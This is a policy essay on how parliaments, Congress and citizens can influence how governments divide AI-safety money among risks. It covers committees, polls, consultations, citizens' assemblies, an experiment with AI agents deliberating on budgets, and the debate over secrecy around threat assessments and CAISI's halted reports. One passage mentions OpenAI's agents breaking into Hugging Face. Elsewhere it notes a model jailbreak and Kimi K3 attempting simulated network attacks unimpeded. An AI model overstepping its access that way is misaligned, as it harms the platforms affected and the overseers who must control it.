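Since the early 18th century, only ministers have been able to propose public spending in the House of Commons, so other MPs could not have offered Obernolte's amendment. Each department sends the House an annual request for money, called an Estimate. MPs can vote to reduce or reject it, but they can't increase it or move money between programmes. Even a successful cut would be a poor way to change AI priorities. If MPs cut £10 million from the Cabinet Office, ministers could decide whether it came from AISI's work on fraud, its work on biological threats, or something unrelated to AI.

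The National Audit Office, Parliament's auditor, can examine whether a department uses its money economically and effectively, but under the National Audit Act 1983 it cannot question the merits of the department's policy objectives. It could report that AISI paid too much for a set of tests, but not that AISI should have worked on a different risk. It could also check whether AISI had a sound method for choosing which risks to work on, and MPs would probably learn more about the allocation from a report on that than from the accounts.

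MPs therefore depend mostly on committees, which need the agency's cooperation. In July 2026 the Business and Trade Committee asked to meet AISI for its inquiry into AI, business and the future of work. In September its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to AISI's director to complain that the request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI had then suggested a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. In the letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he asked for a date in a sitting week and a reply by 15 September.

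AISI's move to the Cabinet Office may explain the delay, since the government announced the move in the same month as the committee's original request. The committee had asked only for a meeting. If that takes two months to arrange, a committee that wanted AISI to justify how it divides its budget would need to start well before its report was due.

Three days before Byrne's letter, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the government thought the incident meant for its safety framework, and whether voluntary commitments from developers were still enough. The minister had two weeks to answer, and Onwurah planned to publish her letter and the reply. None of her questions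 was about money. She could usefully have asked whether AISI had moved any staff or funds to work on rogue agents as a result of the incident.

Onwurah also asked about Matt Clifford, who had taken a senior lobbying job at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research, much of it related to AI. Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked what stopped commercially valuable information from reaching the company. Such scrutiny can affect how money is allocated without changing the budget, because it concerns who may take part in the decision.

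Written questions have produced the most useful figures so far. Ministers' answers in 2025 and 2026 gave the funding for AISI's Alignment Project, which is the closest Britain has come to publishing a figure for spending on loss of control. An MP could next ask how much AISI spent on each of its six research areas in the last financial year, and how many staff worked on each. Ministers can refuse to answer on grounds of cost or national security, but they would have to do so publicly, and it would be hard to argue that even six rounded totals would help attackers.

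### The European Parliament

Members of the European Parliament can propose increases as well as cuts. The Parliament and the Council must agree on the final budget, within ceilings that the EU sets for several years at a time. The Parliament can also press for part of a budget line to stay in reserve until the Commission meets a condition. For example, it could make some of the AI Office's money depend on a breakdown of spending by risk. It can also propose small pilot projects, so a member who thought the AI Office was neglecting manipulation could try to get money for work on that risk.

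After each year ends, the Parliament votes on whether to approve how the Commission carried out the budget. A refusal would embarrass the Commission, but the vote covers too much spending to send a clear message about AI.

Legislators can use written questions to find out how safety resources are divided among risks. Piotr Müller's question about staffing, for example, revealed that the AI Office's safety unit has more than 40 people. The Commission has already divided one testing contract among five risks, so a legislator could follow up by asking how many of the unit's staff work on each one.

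## How citizens influence the allocation

Citizens, unlike legislators, can't appropriate money for a particular risk, so they mostly try to influence the people who decide how much to spend on it. Some channels let citizens give more detail than others, and only some require a reply.

| Channel | What citizens put in | What comes out | Must officials respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | A vote for a candidate or party | A legislature or government | No, though they may lose the next election |
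| Local ballot measure | Yes or no to one question | A decision | Usually, because the result is often binding |
| Consultation | Written comments | A file of comments, sometimes with a summary | Rarely, when the subject is spending |
| Opinion poll | Answers to a pollster's questions | Percentages | No |
| Citizens' assembly | Several days of discussion among people chosen at random | Recommendations | Only where a law or a promise requires it |
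| Participatory budgeting | Proposals for projects and votes on them | A list of projects to fund | Usually, because the government has set money aside beforehand |

### Elections

A vote carries very little information about priorities. There are 120 ways to rank five risks, even before deciding how much to spend on each. A voter choosing between two candidates makes one choice, which also has to cover taxes, healthcare and war. If the winner later moves money from countering fraud to countering biological weapons, nobody can tell from the election result whether voters wanted that.

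The US midterms of November 2026 are the best test so far of whether AI changes votes, and the answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* gives figures from a New York Times/Siena poll, a Gallup ranking and exit polls in three states. Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) covers 16 issues. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) reports a post-election poll by Cygnal, a Republican firm.

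| What pollsters asked | Result for AI |
|---|---|
| The most important issue in the vote for Congress (New York Times/Siena) | Under 1%, for AI and data centres together |
| What drove the vote (Cygnal) | 1%, the lowest of the options |
| Ranking of 11 issues (Gallup) | 10th, ahead of climate change |
| "Very important" to the vote (Pew) | 44%, 11th of 16 issues |
| A crucial or major factor in the vote (state exit polls) | 55% in Ohio, 57% in Texas, 53% in Mississippi, for AI and data centres together |

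These results are compatible because many voters gave AI some weight, but very few put it ahead of everything else. In CNN's exit poll, reported in The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026), six other issues made up 100% of the answers about voters' top concern, so AI either wasn't an option or almost no one chose it. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran ranked highest.

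Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the election. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, calls AI perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the backlash against the governing party. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. The polls fit Hashim's view better, since AI doesn't rank anywhere near fifth in any of them.

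Voters were much clearer about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. Mills reports that the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures against data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. A ballot measure covers one question, so its result is easier to interpret than a candidate's victory. But people objected largely to electricity bills, water use and environmental damage, so we can't tell from these votes whether they think CAISI should test for biological weapons.

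Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told the same webinar that voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control. That gives politicians a reason to act on AI but leaves them free to choose how. Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in Congress, promised to protect Americans' "jobs, freedom, and lives" from AI billionaires (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). That promise covers most of the risks a government could fund work on. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) notes that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus among them.

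The election will affect spending mainly by changing who runs the committees. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* predicts that hearings and demands for documents will come first, and notes that AI measures may have to be attached to appropriations bills because the president could veto them as separate bills. Citizens who want to influence how the money is divided among risks would have a better chance by writing to a member of an appropriations committee than by voting.

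Citizens would be competing with well-funded groups for and against AI regulation. These groups spent roughly $60 million on one Democratic primary in Manhattan in June, according to EIN Presswire's *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026). That is six times what Congress gives CAISI in a year.

### Consultations

In a consultation, people can do more than vote: they can name a risk, explain why it matters and suggest what to cut. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires agencies to take public comments on most proposed regulations, and courts expect them to answer the significant ones. But the act exempts grants and contracts, so an agency can change which AI research it pays for without inviting public comment.

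In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined three consultations on AI policy. They sorted respondents by type, checked how widely each government had advertised its consultation, and looked for signs that it had used the replies.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Responsible AI | AI models that anyone can download | A national plan for ethical and sustainable AI |
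| Time allowed | Two months in 2023 | Five weeks in 2024 | Nine days in 2024 |
| Replies | 510 | 326 | 73 |
| Who replied | Individuals 36%, firms 24%, universities and think tanks 15%, non-profits 14% | Individuals 74%, firms 9%, universities and think tanks 8%, non-profits 5% | Academics 58%, private sector 25%, public bodies and their staff 11% |
| Evidence that officials used the replies | A response that tied some comments to measures | None beyond a statement that the government had asked for comments | A statement that comments had improved the plan, with no changes marked |

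The Australian shares are based on the 447 submissions that the government published. In all three countries, far less than 1% of the population replied. Individuals made up a high share of the American respondents, but Aaronson and Moreno judge that most respondents were insiders with a stake in whether models stay open. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few.

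Colombia's ministry published its final plan six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included the relevant ones, but they found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content. There were only 73 replies, so six days may have been enough to read them all, but it left little time to reconsider the plan.

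Of the three governments, Australia did the most to reach people. Besides taking written submissions, it held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and 11 smaller meetings with a total attendance of 204. Its interim response in January 2024 linked the creation of a temporary expert group to comments asking for specialised oversight. Aaronson and Moreno still decline to call any of the three governments responsive. That seems harsh on Australia, which at least showed respondents what came of some of their suggestions, although the expert group lasted only until September 2024.

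None of these governments asked how it should divide money among risks. If one did, its respondents would probably be even less representative, because security companies have staff who write submissions and most victims of fraud do not. A government could reduce this problem by publishing the main reasons people gave for moving money and saying why it accepted or rejected each, instead of counting how many people made each argument. The publicity condition in health care requires much the same. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that on average only 32% of citizens in member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

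Officials have a firmer duty to reply to petitions. The British government answers petitions on Parliament's website that reach 10,000 signatures, and MPs consider those with 100,000 for debate. The European Commission must give its reasons for accepting or refusing a European Citizens' Initiative, which needs a million signatures, including a minimum number from each of at least seven EU countries. Because an initiative has to ask for a law, it would suit a demand that the AI Office publish its spending by risk better than a demand for another €2 million for work on manipulation.

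### Polls

Polls can reach people who would never write to a ministry, because pollsters choose whom to ask. Officials can ignore the results, and those who want to use them would usually struggle to turn them into a budget.

Most poll questions about AI don't help a government choose between risks, because respondents can say they are worried about all of them. EIN Presswire cites a December 2025 YouGov poll in which 77% of Americans were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity, and a Pew survey in which 57% rated AI's risks to society as high. *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026) reports that 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's effects on the environment, up from 41% a year earlier. A minister who learned that large majorities feared both extinction and water shortages would still not know which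 work to cut.

People also can't rank a risk they haven't noticed. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) showed 960 Americans scenarios, based on reported incidents, in which an imaginary AI system went wrong, such as a chatbot giving a false answer. Participants were widely aware of failures visible in the system's output, but they often missed failures that began earlier, such as developers collecting or using data badly. Given a concrete situation, they thought of a wide range of possible harms, so abstract poll questions may understate how perceptive the public is.

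In June 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public participation in technology, ran a survey with OpenAI. It showed about 1,000 Americans, selected to resemble the population, pairs of statements about AI and asked which statement in each pair mattered more to them. Participants could also add their own statements. Software then estimated how often each statement would be chosen over another picked at random. Participants' main concerns included relying too heavily on a technology they don't understand, and they wanted stronger regulation.

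A list made this way ranks the problems, and the British, American and European governments haven't published such a ranking. The list doesn't show how much to spend on each problem, and the participants didn't hear what work on each would cost.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly gives people time to learn before they agree on recommendations. Organisers choose members by lottery, adjust the mix to match the population, and let members question experts.

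Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in early 2024, while it chaired the meetings of EU ministers. Sixty randomly chosen people met over three weekends and produced nine messages for European policymakers. They were asked about Europe's approach to AI in general, so they did not propose how to divide money. In 2025 the European Commission brought together 150 randomly chosen citizens to discuss the EU's next long-term budget. This shows that an assembly can consider spending, although its advice did not bind the Commission.

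The rules set before an assembly meets determine whether officials have to respond to it. The parliament of Belgium's small German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The parliament must debate each assembly's recommendations and explain any it rejects. A national parliament could adopt the same rule for an assembly on AI risks. Assembly members would then learn why any of their recommendations were rejected, even if ministers kept the final decision.

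Assemblies are slow and cover few subjects. AISI found that AI's cyber abilities were doubling in under five months. At that rate, they would double at least twice in the year an assembly might take to organise, hear evidence and report. Assemblies are therefore better suited to lasting questions, such as how much a government should favour preventing rare disasters over reducing common harms, than to deciding how to split this year's spending between two kinds of cyberattack risk.

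### Dividing a budget alongside AI agents

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested a faster form of deliberation in which AI agents speak for people. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. They first had agents write policy statements on behalf of invented people, and the agents agreed at the earliest possible moment. Of 1,000 sets of rules for groups of AI agents, 916 required human approval for some kinds of action. Disagreement persisted only after the researchers introduced a budget, in which more for one aim meant less for another.

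In the main experiment, 746 Americans divided an imaginary budget among four aims. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, race and political affiliation. Each person went through three processes in random order, on topics drawn at random from six: biological research, cybersecurity, deepfakes, the economy, education and privacy.

- **Direct Discussion.** The participant argued in a text chat with four AI agents that played invented people, while another AI system drafted the budget and revised it as the discussion went on.
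- **Pluralistic Agents.** An AI agent interviewed the participant, then took the participant's place in the chat.
- **Single AI.** One AI system interviewed the participant, read four mock interviews with invented people, and wrote the budget by itself.

Participants gave Direct Discussion an average satisfaction score of 7.6 out of 10, Pluralistic Agents 6.9 and Single AI 6.1. They rated Direct Discussion and Pluralistic Agents about equally fair, and both fairer than Single AI. Anthis and colleagues emphasise that Pluralistic Agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between Single AI and Direct Discussion, which matches the results of a separate questionnaire about usefulness and satisfaction. On the ten-point scale, the agents closed 0.8 points of the 1.5-point gap, only a little over half.

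People's own preferred budget allocations also moved, by an average of 15.4 percentage points in Direct Discussion and 13.9 in Pluralistic Agents, a small but statistically significant difference. No group answered the budget question twice without a discussion in between, so part of each shift may come from people giving slightly different answers when asked again. The shifts also don't show that the new allocations were better.

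The experiment resembled real budgeting less than its subject suggests. Participants divided money within a single topic, so nobody had to choose between cyberattacks and biological weapons. For cybersecurity, the four aims were using AI to defend computer systems, making AI companies pay for attacks carried out with their products, certifying companies against security standards, and giving people better tools to protect themselves. Legal liability costs a government very little compared with building defences, so giving each aim 25% would make no sense as a spending plan. The percentages probably reflect how much participants cared about each aim. No real money depended on the answers, and no participant talked to another person.

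**Who gets more influence.** The researchers also ran 5,947 discussions in which AI systems played the citizens as well as their agents. They compared the budget each invented citizen wanted with the one the group produced, scoring the match as

100 − ½ Σ |pᵢ − gᵢ|,

where pᵢ is the percentage the citizen wanted for aim i and gᵢ is the percentage it got. If a citizen wanted 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the score is 90, because 10% of the money is in the wrong place.

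Citizens got more of what they wanted if they told their agents to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Stating exact percentages and speaking later in each round also helped. Telling an agent to argue more logically or more emotionally made no significant difference. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 gained the most influence, and those based on Mistral Large gained the least.

In a second set of 6,000 discussions, which used only Google's models, a group's budget matched its own members' wishes 6.2 points better than those of people outside the group. Each extra ten words per message added 0.36 points, and each step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness added 0.34. If these effects hold across the whole range and add up, a citizen who went from terse and very cooperative to wordy and stubborn would gain about 6.5 points, roughly as much as from having an agent in the discussion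 at all.

So the system would reward people who knew how to instruct their agents, and once everybody did, the discussion might fill up with long-winded agents that refused to compromise. A designer could set a word limit or rotate the speaking order. It would be harder to stop people from asking for stubborn agents, because participants whose agents were less cooperative liked the process more. One participant felt that their milder agent had been "steamrolled". About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about this kind of manipulation.

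**Using information the public can't see.** Anthis and colleagues suggest that agents could deliberate on policies that depend on private information, which governments and companies can't readily share. A citizen would tell an agent what matters to them, the agent would read the secret assessment, and the public would see only the agreed budget. They did not test this. The citizen couldn't check whether officials had given the agent all the evidence, or whether the agent had understood it. The citizen also couldn't reconsider their priorities after reading the assessment, so the agent would have to guess whether, for example, someone who had told it to favour work on fraud would have changed their mind.

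### Participatory budgeting

In participatory budgeting, the government sets aside money and lets residents decide how to spend it. The best-known scheme began in 1989 in Porto Alegre, Brazil. Residents met in their districts and ranked needs such as paving, sewers and housing. The city then divided its investment money using a formula based on each district's ranking, its population and how badly it lacked the service. Unlike AISI's criteria for choosing research, the formula had explicit weights, so residents could check the result.

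Correlations in de Renzio and Wehner's review suggested that Brazilian cities with participatory budgeting spent more on health and education. The economist Sónia Gonçalves produced stronger evidence in *The Effects of Participatory Budgeting on Municipal Expenditures and Infant Mortality in Brazil* (2014), which compared changes between 1990 and 2004 in cities that adopted participatory budgeting with changes in those that didn't. Adoption raised the share of spending that went to health and sanitation by two to three percentage points, and infant deaths fell by one to two per thousand births. But cities did not adopt the scheme at random, and some may have done so because new leaders already intended to spend more on poor districts.

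It is less clear what would produce the same benefit for AI. Residents of Porto Alegre knew better than the city's engineers which streets had no sewers, and they could see afterwards whether the city had built them. Few people know as much about how a model might help someone make a pathogen, and nobody can observe an attack that was prevented. But citizens know things about fraud, manipulation and automated decisions that officials may miss, so a government could begin with a small grant fund for those harms. For example, AISI could set aside part of its £5 million Challenge Fund, have specialists remove unworkable proposals, and let a randomly chosen panel divide the money among the rest.

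### Does public influence improve the allocation?

For its 1987 report *Unfinished Business*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had about 75 of its managers and experts compare 31 environmental problems by the cancers, other illnesses, ecological damage and economic losses they caused. The agency's priorities were closer to public concern, as measured by opinion polls, than to its own experts' ranking.

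The public worried greatly about hazardous waste sites, for example, and the agency put a large effort into them, but the experts rated their overall risk as medium or low. The experts considered indoor air pollution and global warming much more serious than the public did, and the agency did comparatively little about either. Public concern affected the budget mostly through Congress. In the late 1970s, news coverage of chemicals buried under homes at Love Canal, in New York State, alarmed the country, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to pay for cleaning up such sites.

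The experts do look far-sighted on global warming, but the gap between their ranking and the public's does not establish that the public distorted the budget. The comparison left out the cost of reducing each problem, so Hammitt's objection to budgeting by rank applies. The experts also relied on their own judgment where data were missing. They deliberately left out qualities such as whether people had accepted a risk voluntarily, which may explain some of the gap.

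Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations, thinks much of such a gap comes from error. In *Risk and Reason* (2002) and *Laws of Fear* (2005), he describes how people judge a danger by how easily they recall an example, so one widely reported case can make a rare event seem common. They also ignore how unlikely an outcome is when it frightens them enough. Politicians who follow these fears spend heavily in response to the last disaster. Sunstein would give more weight to experts and cost-benefit analysis but leave the final choice to democratic institutions.

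The psychologist Paul Slovic draws a different lesson from similar evidence. His *Perception of Risk* (1987) describes a study in which people ranked 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings closely followed annual deaths. Laypeople also considered whether a technology could cause a catastrophe, whether those exposed could control it, and whether scientists understood it. On this view, their rankings were answers to a broader question, not mistaken estimates of deaths. Loss of control over AI would score badly on all three of these criteria, which a government that counted only expected deaths would ignore.

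*Fear of Democracy* (2006), a review of Sunstein's book by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, Slovic and others, took the argument further by claiming that people's views of risk follow their ideas of a good society. For example, people who distrust big business tend to find industrial pollution dangerous, while people who prize individual enterprise tend to doubt that it is. If so, a government that overrides the public for the sake of accuracy may be overriding the public's values. Sunstein replied that a factual mistake is still a mistake even if its source is cultural.

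That reply seems right, but an official can't use it to tell which public views are mistakes. One way to find out is to give people the relevant facts and ask again. Suppose citizens want more money spent on preventing biological attacks than on preventing fraud. If they change their minds after hearing how unlikely an attack is, their first answer rested on a misunderstanding. If they still want it because they care more about avoiding a catastrophe than about the average loss, officials have no expert grounds for calling them wrong.

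The facts about AI risk are in dispute, and whoever presents them has a lot of influence. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, who runs an institute that warns of extinction from AI, gave a talk, and Kestin presented counterarguments in the conversation that followed. Respondents estimated the chance that AI will wipe out or permanently disempower humanity if companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from about 50% before the event to about 70% after it. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

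The audience had chosen to attend, and may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. A sceptical speaker might have moved the newcomers the other way. An assembly on AI risks will need several speakers who disagree, and its organisers should check whether members reach similar conclusions when the order of the speakers changes.

The public and experts differ most clearly on how AI will affect jobs. A 2025 Pew study cited by EIN Presswire found that 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. But 55% of each group said they were highly concerned about biased decisions by AI. Britain dropped bias from AISI's remit in the same year. British opinion may differ from American opinion, but these figures suggest that concern about bias isn't limited to people who don't understand the technology.

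Polls have asked the public and AI researchers different questions about extinction. Kestin and Soares cite a July 2023 poll in which 70% of US voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was 5% and the average was 16.2%. These results don't conflict, because a researcher who puts the chance at 5% could easily agree that reducing it should be a priority. Both surveys are three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

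Experts also disagree with each other. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in China with contributions from companies and experts in several countries, ranks criminal misuse, false information and failures in critical systems first among current concerns. It treats the effects on employment as a slower problem that governments should monitor. The Delphi panel, however, placed both unemployment and environmental harm among the five risks it thought most likely to cause a catastrophe even after mitigation.

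Americans express strong concern about AI's effects on jobs and the environment, so on these subjects they are closer to the Delphi panel than one would expect if the public were simply mistaken about AI risks. Neither subject appears among the five risks in the EU's testing contract or the threats that NIST names for CAISI. There may be good reasons for that. A laboratory that tests models can do little about unemployment, and taxes, training or planning rules may reduce these harms more cheaply than AI safety research. Governments could publish those reasons without revealing anything to an attacker.

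## The case for secrecy about threat assessments

Governments find it harder to explain their spending on the risks of weapons and cyberattacks than on the risk of unemployment, because a full explanation may include facts useful to an attacker.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that true information will cause harm or help someone cause it. He points out that anyone who wants to do great damage must search through many possible methods, most of which would fail. Officials who work out which dangers are the most serious have done part of that search. A more accurate threat assessment is therefore more useful to an attacker.

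Publication also can't be undone, whereas officials who keep an assessment secret can still publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how much harm a document would do. It applies strongly to AI, because officials have had only a few years to learn which details matter.

### How disclosure can do harm

A threat assessment can point attackers to a method that works. Bostrom distinguishes the hazard of specific data, such as a weapon design, from the hazard of a general idea, which can be dangerous even without details. A third kind, the attention hazard, arises when someone draws attention to a danger that was already public.

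In one real case of the attention hazard, Ayman al-Zawahiri, an ally of Osama bin Laden, wrote in a 1999 memo that he and his associates had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. A reporter later found the memo on a computer in Kabul.

An assessment can also reveal weak defences, for example by naming the hospitals that would take longest to recover from an attack. It can expose a source, too. If only three people knew that a hostile state was training a model to attack power networks, and the British government published this, that state would have a short list of suspects. Britain would then lose the source, and its next assessment would be worse.

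Publishing test questions can spoil them, because models may then train on them, even by accident. In a new testing programme, NIST keeps the data secret for this reason, as Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*.

Companies have secrets too. A developer that lost one through a government report might refuse to lend AISI or CAISI its next unreleased model.

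Finally, an adversary may combine facts that are harmless separately. Lawyers call this idea the mosaic theory. In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the US Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of researchers and universities that had worked on an old programme. The Court reasoned in part that a foreign intelligence service can piece together important details from trivial ones.

### Which harms apply to priorities

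All of these harms can follow from publishing a full assessment. They apply much less to the other four levels of disclosure.

| Harm | List of risks | Reasons | Ranking | Money for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing to a method | Very little | Yes, if they mention how easy an attack is | Very little | Very little |
| Showing thin defences | No | Only if they name a target | Very little | Yes, if the sum is for one particular defence |
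| Exposing a source | No | Yes, if they rest on secret intelligence | Yes, if it changes without a public cause | Yes, if it changes without a public cause |
| Spoiling tests | No | No | No | Very little |
| Breaching company confidences | No | Only if they describe an unreleased model | No | No |
| Completing a mosaic | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |

Bostrom would probably object to the first row. He argues that a country that focuses its public discussion on defence against one kind of weapon signals to adversaries that the weapon is promising. That may have been true of biological weapons in the 1990s, but it is hard to believe that adversaries would learn this from a list of "cyberattack, biological weapons, chemical weapons" in 2026, when governments and AI companies have been naming these dangers for years.

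Al-Zawahiri's memo supports a narrower worry, about publishing the reasons for concern rather than the list of risks. The claim that the weapons were easy to make caught his attention. Officials could avoid this by publishing how much harm an attack would do but not how easy it would be. However, ease is a large part of likelihood, so the public couldn't fully check the officials' reasons without it.

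A sudden change in a ranking can expose an intelligence source only if nothing public explains it. Britain's cyber agency has publicly reported a sharp rise in AI-assisted attacks, so a foreign government would learn nothing about British spies if cyberattack moved up the list now. It might learn something if chemical weapons moved up in a year when there was no public sign of a growing threat.

The mosaic theory is the most troublesome of these arguments because almost any fact could reveal something sensitive when combined with others. The legal scholar David Pozen argued in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005) that judges can rarely test such claims, so agencies can use them to withhold almost anything. Many details about CAISI are already public, including the job titles and salaries in NIST's budget request and the contracts that its suppliers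 announce. A rounded total for biological testing would add little to these. An official who disagrees ought to be able to tell a judge, in private if necessary, which other facts would make that total sensitive.

### When a low figure reveals a weakness

The case for secrecy comes closest to applying to the priorities themselves when they are published as spending figures. If a government publishes a very small budget for defence against some kind of attack, an attacker may conclude that the defence is poor.

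How much an attacker learns from a published spending figure depends on how broad the category is. Suppose the attacker initially sees a 30% chance that the defences are weak. Suppose also that low spending in a broad category is twice as likely when defences are weak as when they are strong. After reading a low figure, the attacker should put the chance at 46%. If the figure covers only the security of one named water system, a low sum might be ten times as likely when defences are weak, and the chance would rise to 81%.

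The first ratio is low because spending on a broad risk can be small for many innocent reasons. The work may be cheap, another department may be paying for it, or private companies may have dealt with most of the problem. AISI's money also goes mainly to testing and research, so criminals who found out that it spent only £500,000 a year on fraud would learn very little about any particular bank's defences.

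Secrecy leaves the weakness in place, because legislators can't correct a sum they never see. But an attacker can act within weeks, while Congress needs a year or more to change a budget. Publishing the figure would therefore be hard to justify for a narrow defence that the government can't quickly repair and that attackers don't already know is weak. This objection doesn't apply once the government has repaired the weakness, or to a total for something as broad as "biological threats".

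Withholding only the embarrassing figures doesn't work either. If a government publishes sums for five risks and leaves the sixth blank, people will guess that the sixth is low. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that buyers reason the same way about a seller who keeps quiet about a product's quality. To prevent this guess, officials would have to choose which kinds of figure to withhold before they knew the amounts, and keep some large sums secret along with the small ones.

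### How CAISI's public reports were halted

In 2026, the White House restricted which test results on AI models CAISI could publish. The restriction didn't concern budget priorities, but it shows how secrecy can spread once security officials take charge of a subject.

CAISI had been fairly open until then, at least about Chinese models. NIST lists CAISI's evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the tests CAISI ran with its British counterpart on models before their release. In November 2025 CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking and found it the most capable Chinese model yet, but behind the leading American ones.

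Most of CAISI's work never reached the public. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing.

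On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects secret government networks, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could choose to give the government access to these models, under nondisclosure rules, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them. The order gave NIST only a consulting role.

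The order made only the cyber benchmarking secret. It did not direct CAISI to stop publishing, and it did not mention biological or chemical weapons. It also allowed agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article relied on unnamed sources and also appeared in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down a May announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

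The administration does not seem to have publicly explained the halt. A spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* connects the decision to fears that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing; both explanations could be right.

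Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter dated 26 June to let CAISI resume publishing its research "to the extent possible". His office released the letter on 30 June as *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). Budd accepted that the NSA should have a role, but argued that CAISI's findings helped other researchers and warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

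The halt was not complete, as two assessments came out in July. On 17 July CAISI (2026) published an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which matched the cyber abilities of an American model released about four months earlier. Six days later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

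That last fact might help a criminal, but a criminal could also learn it by trying the model, and companies need the warning. CAISI also had less reason to worry about revealing confidential information, since GLM-5.2 was already free to download and Kimi K3 was about to be. So the usual reasons for secrecy explain why CAISI might publish reports on these models and withhold its work on unreleased American ones.

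In early August, five Democratic senators wrote a letter complaining about the secrecy surrounding a Commerce Department order. On 12 June, the department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its models, citing a security concern that it did not disclose. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department lifted the last restrictions on 30 June.

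In the letter, published on 4 August in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), the senators said the concern was later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. They asked what standards the administration used to judge a model a security risk and which agencies made that judgment. They did not mention the halt to CAISI's reports.

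In a letter of 13 August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026), Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with China, asked the Commerce Secretary to justify blocking the reports. His main complaint was that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan required it to do so where appropriate. It is hard to see how telling people that a chatbot repeats the Chinese government's views would harm security.

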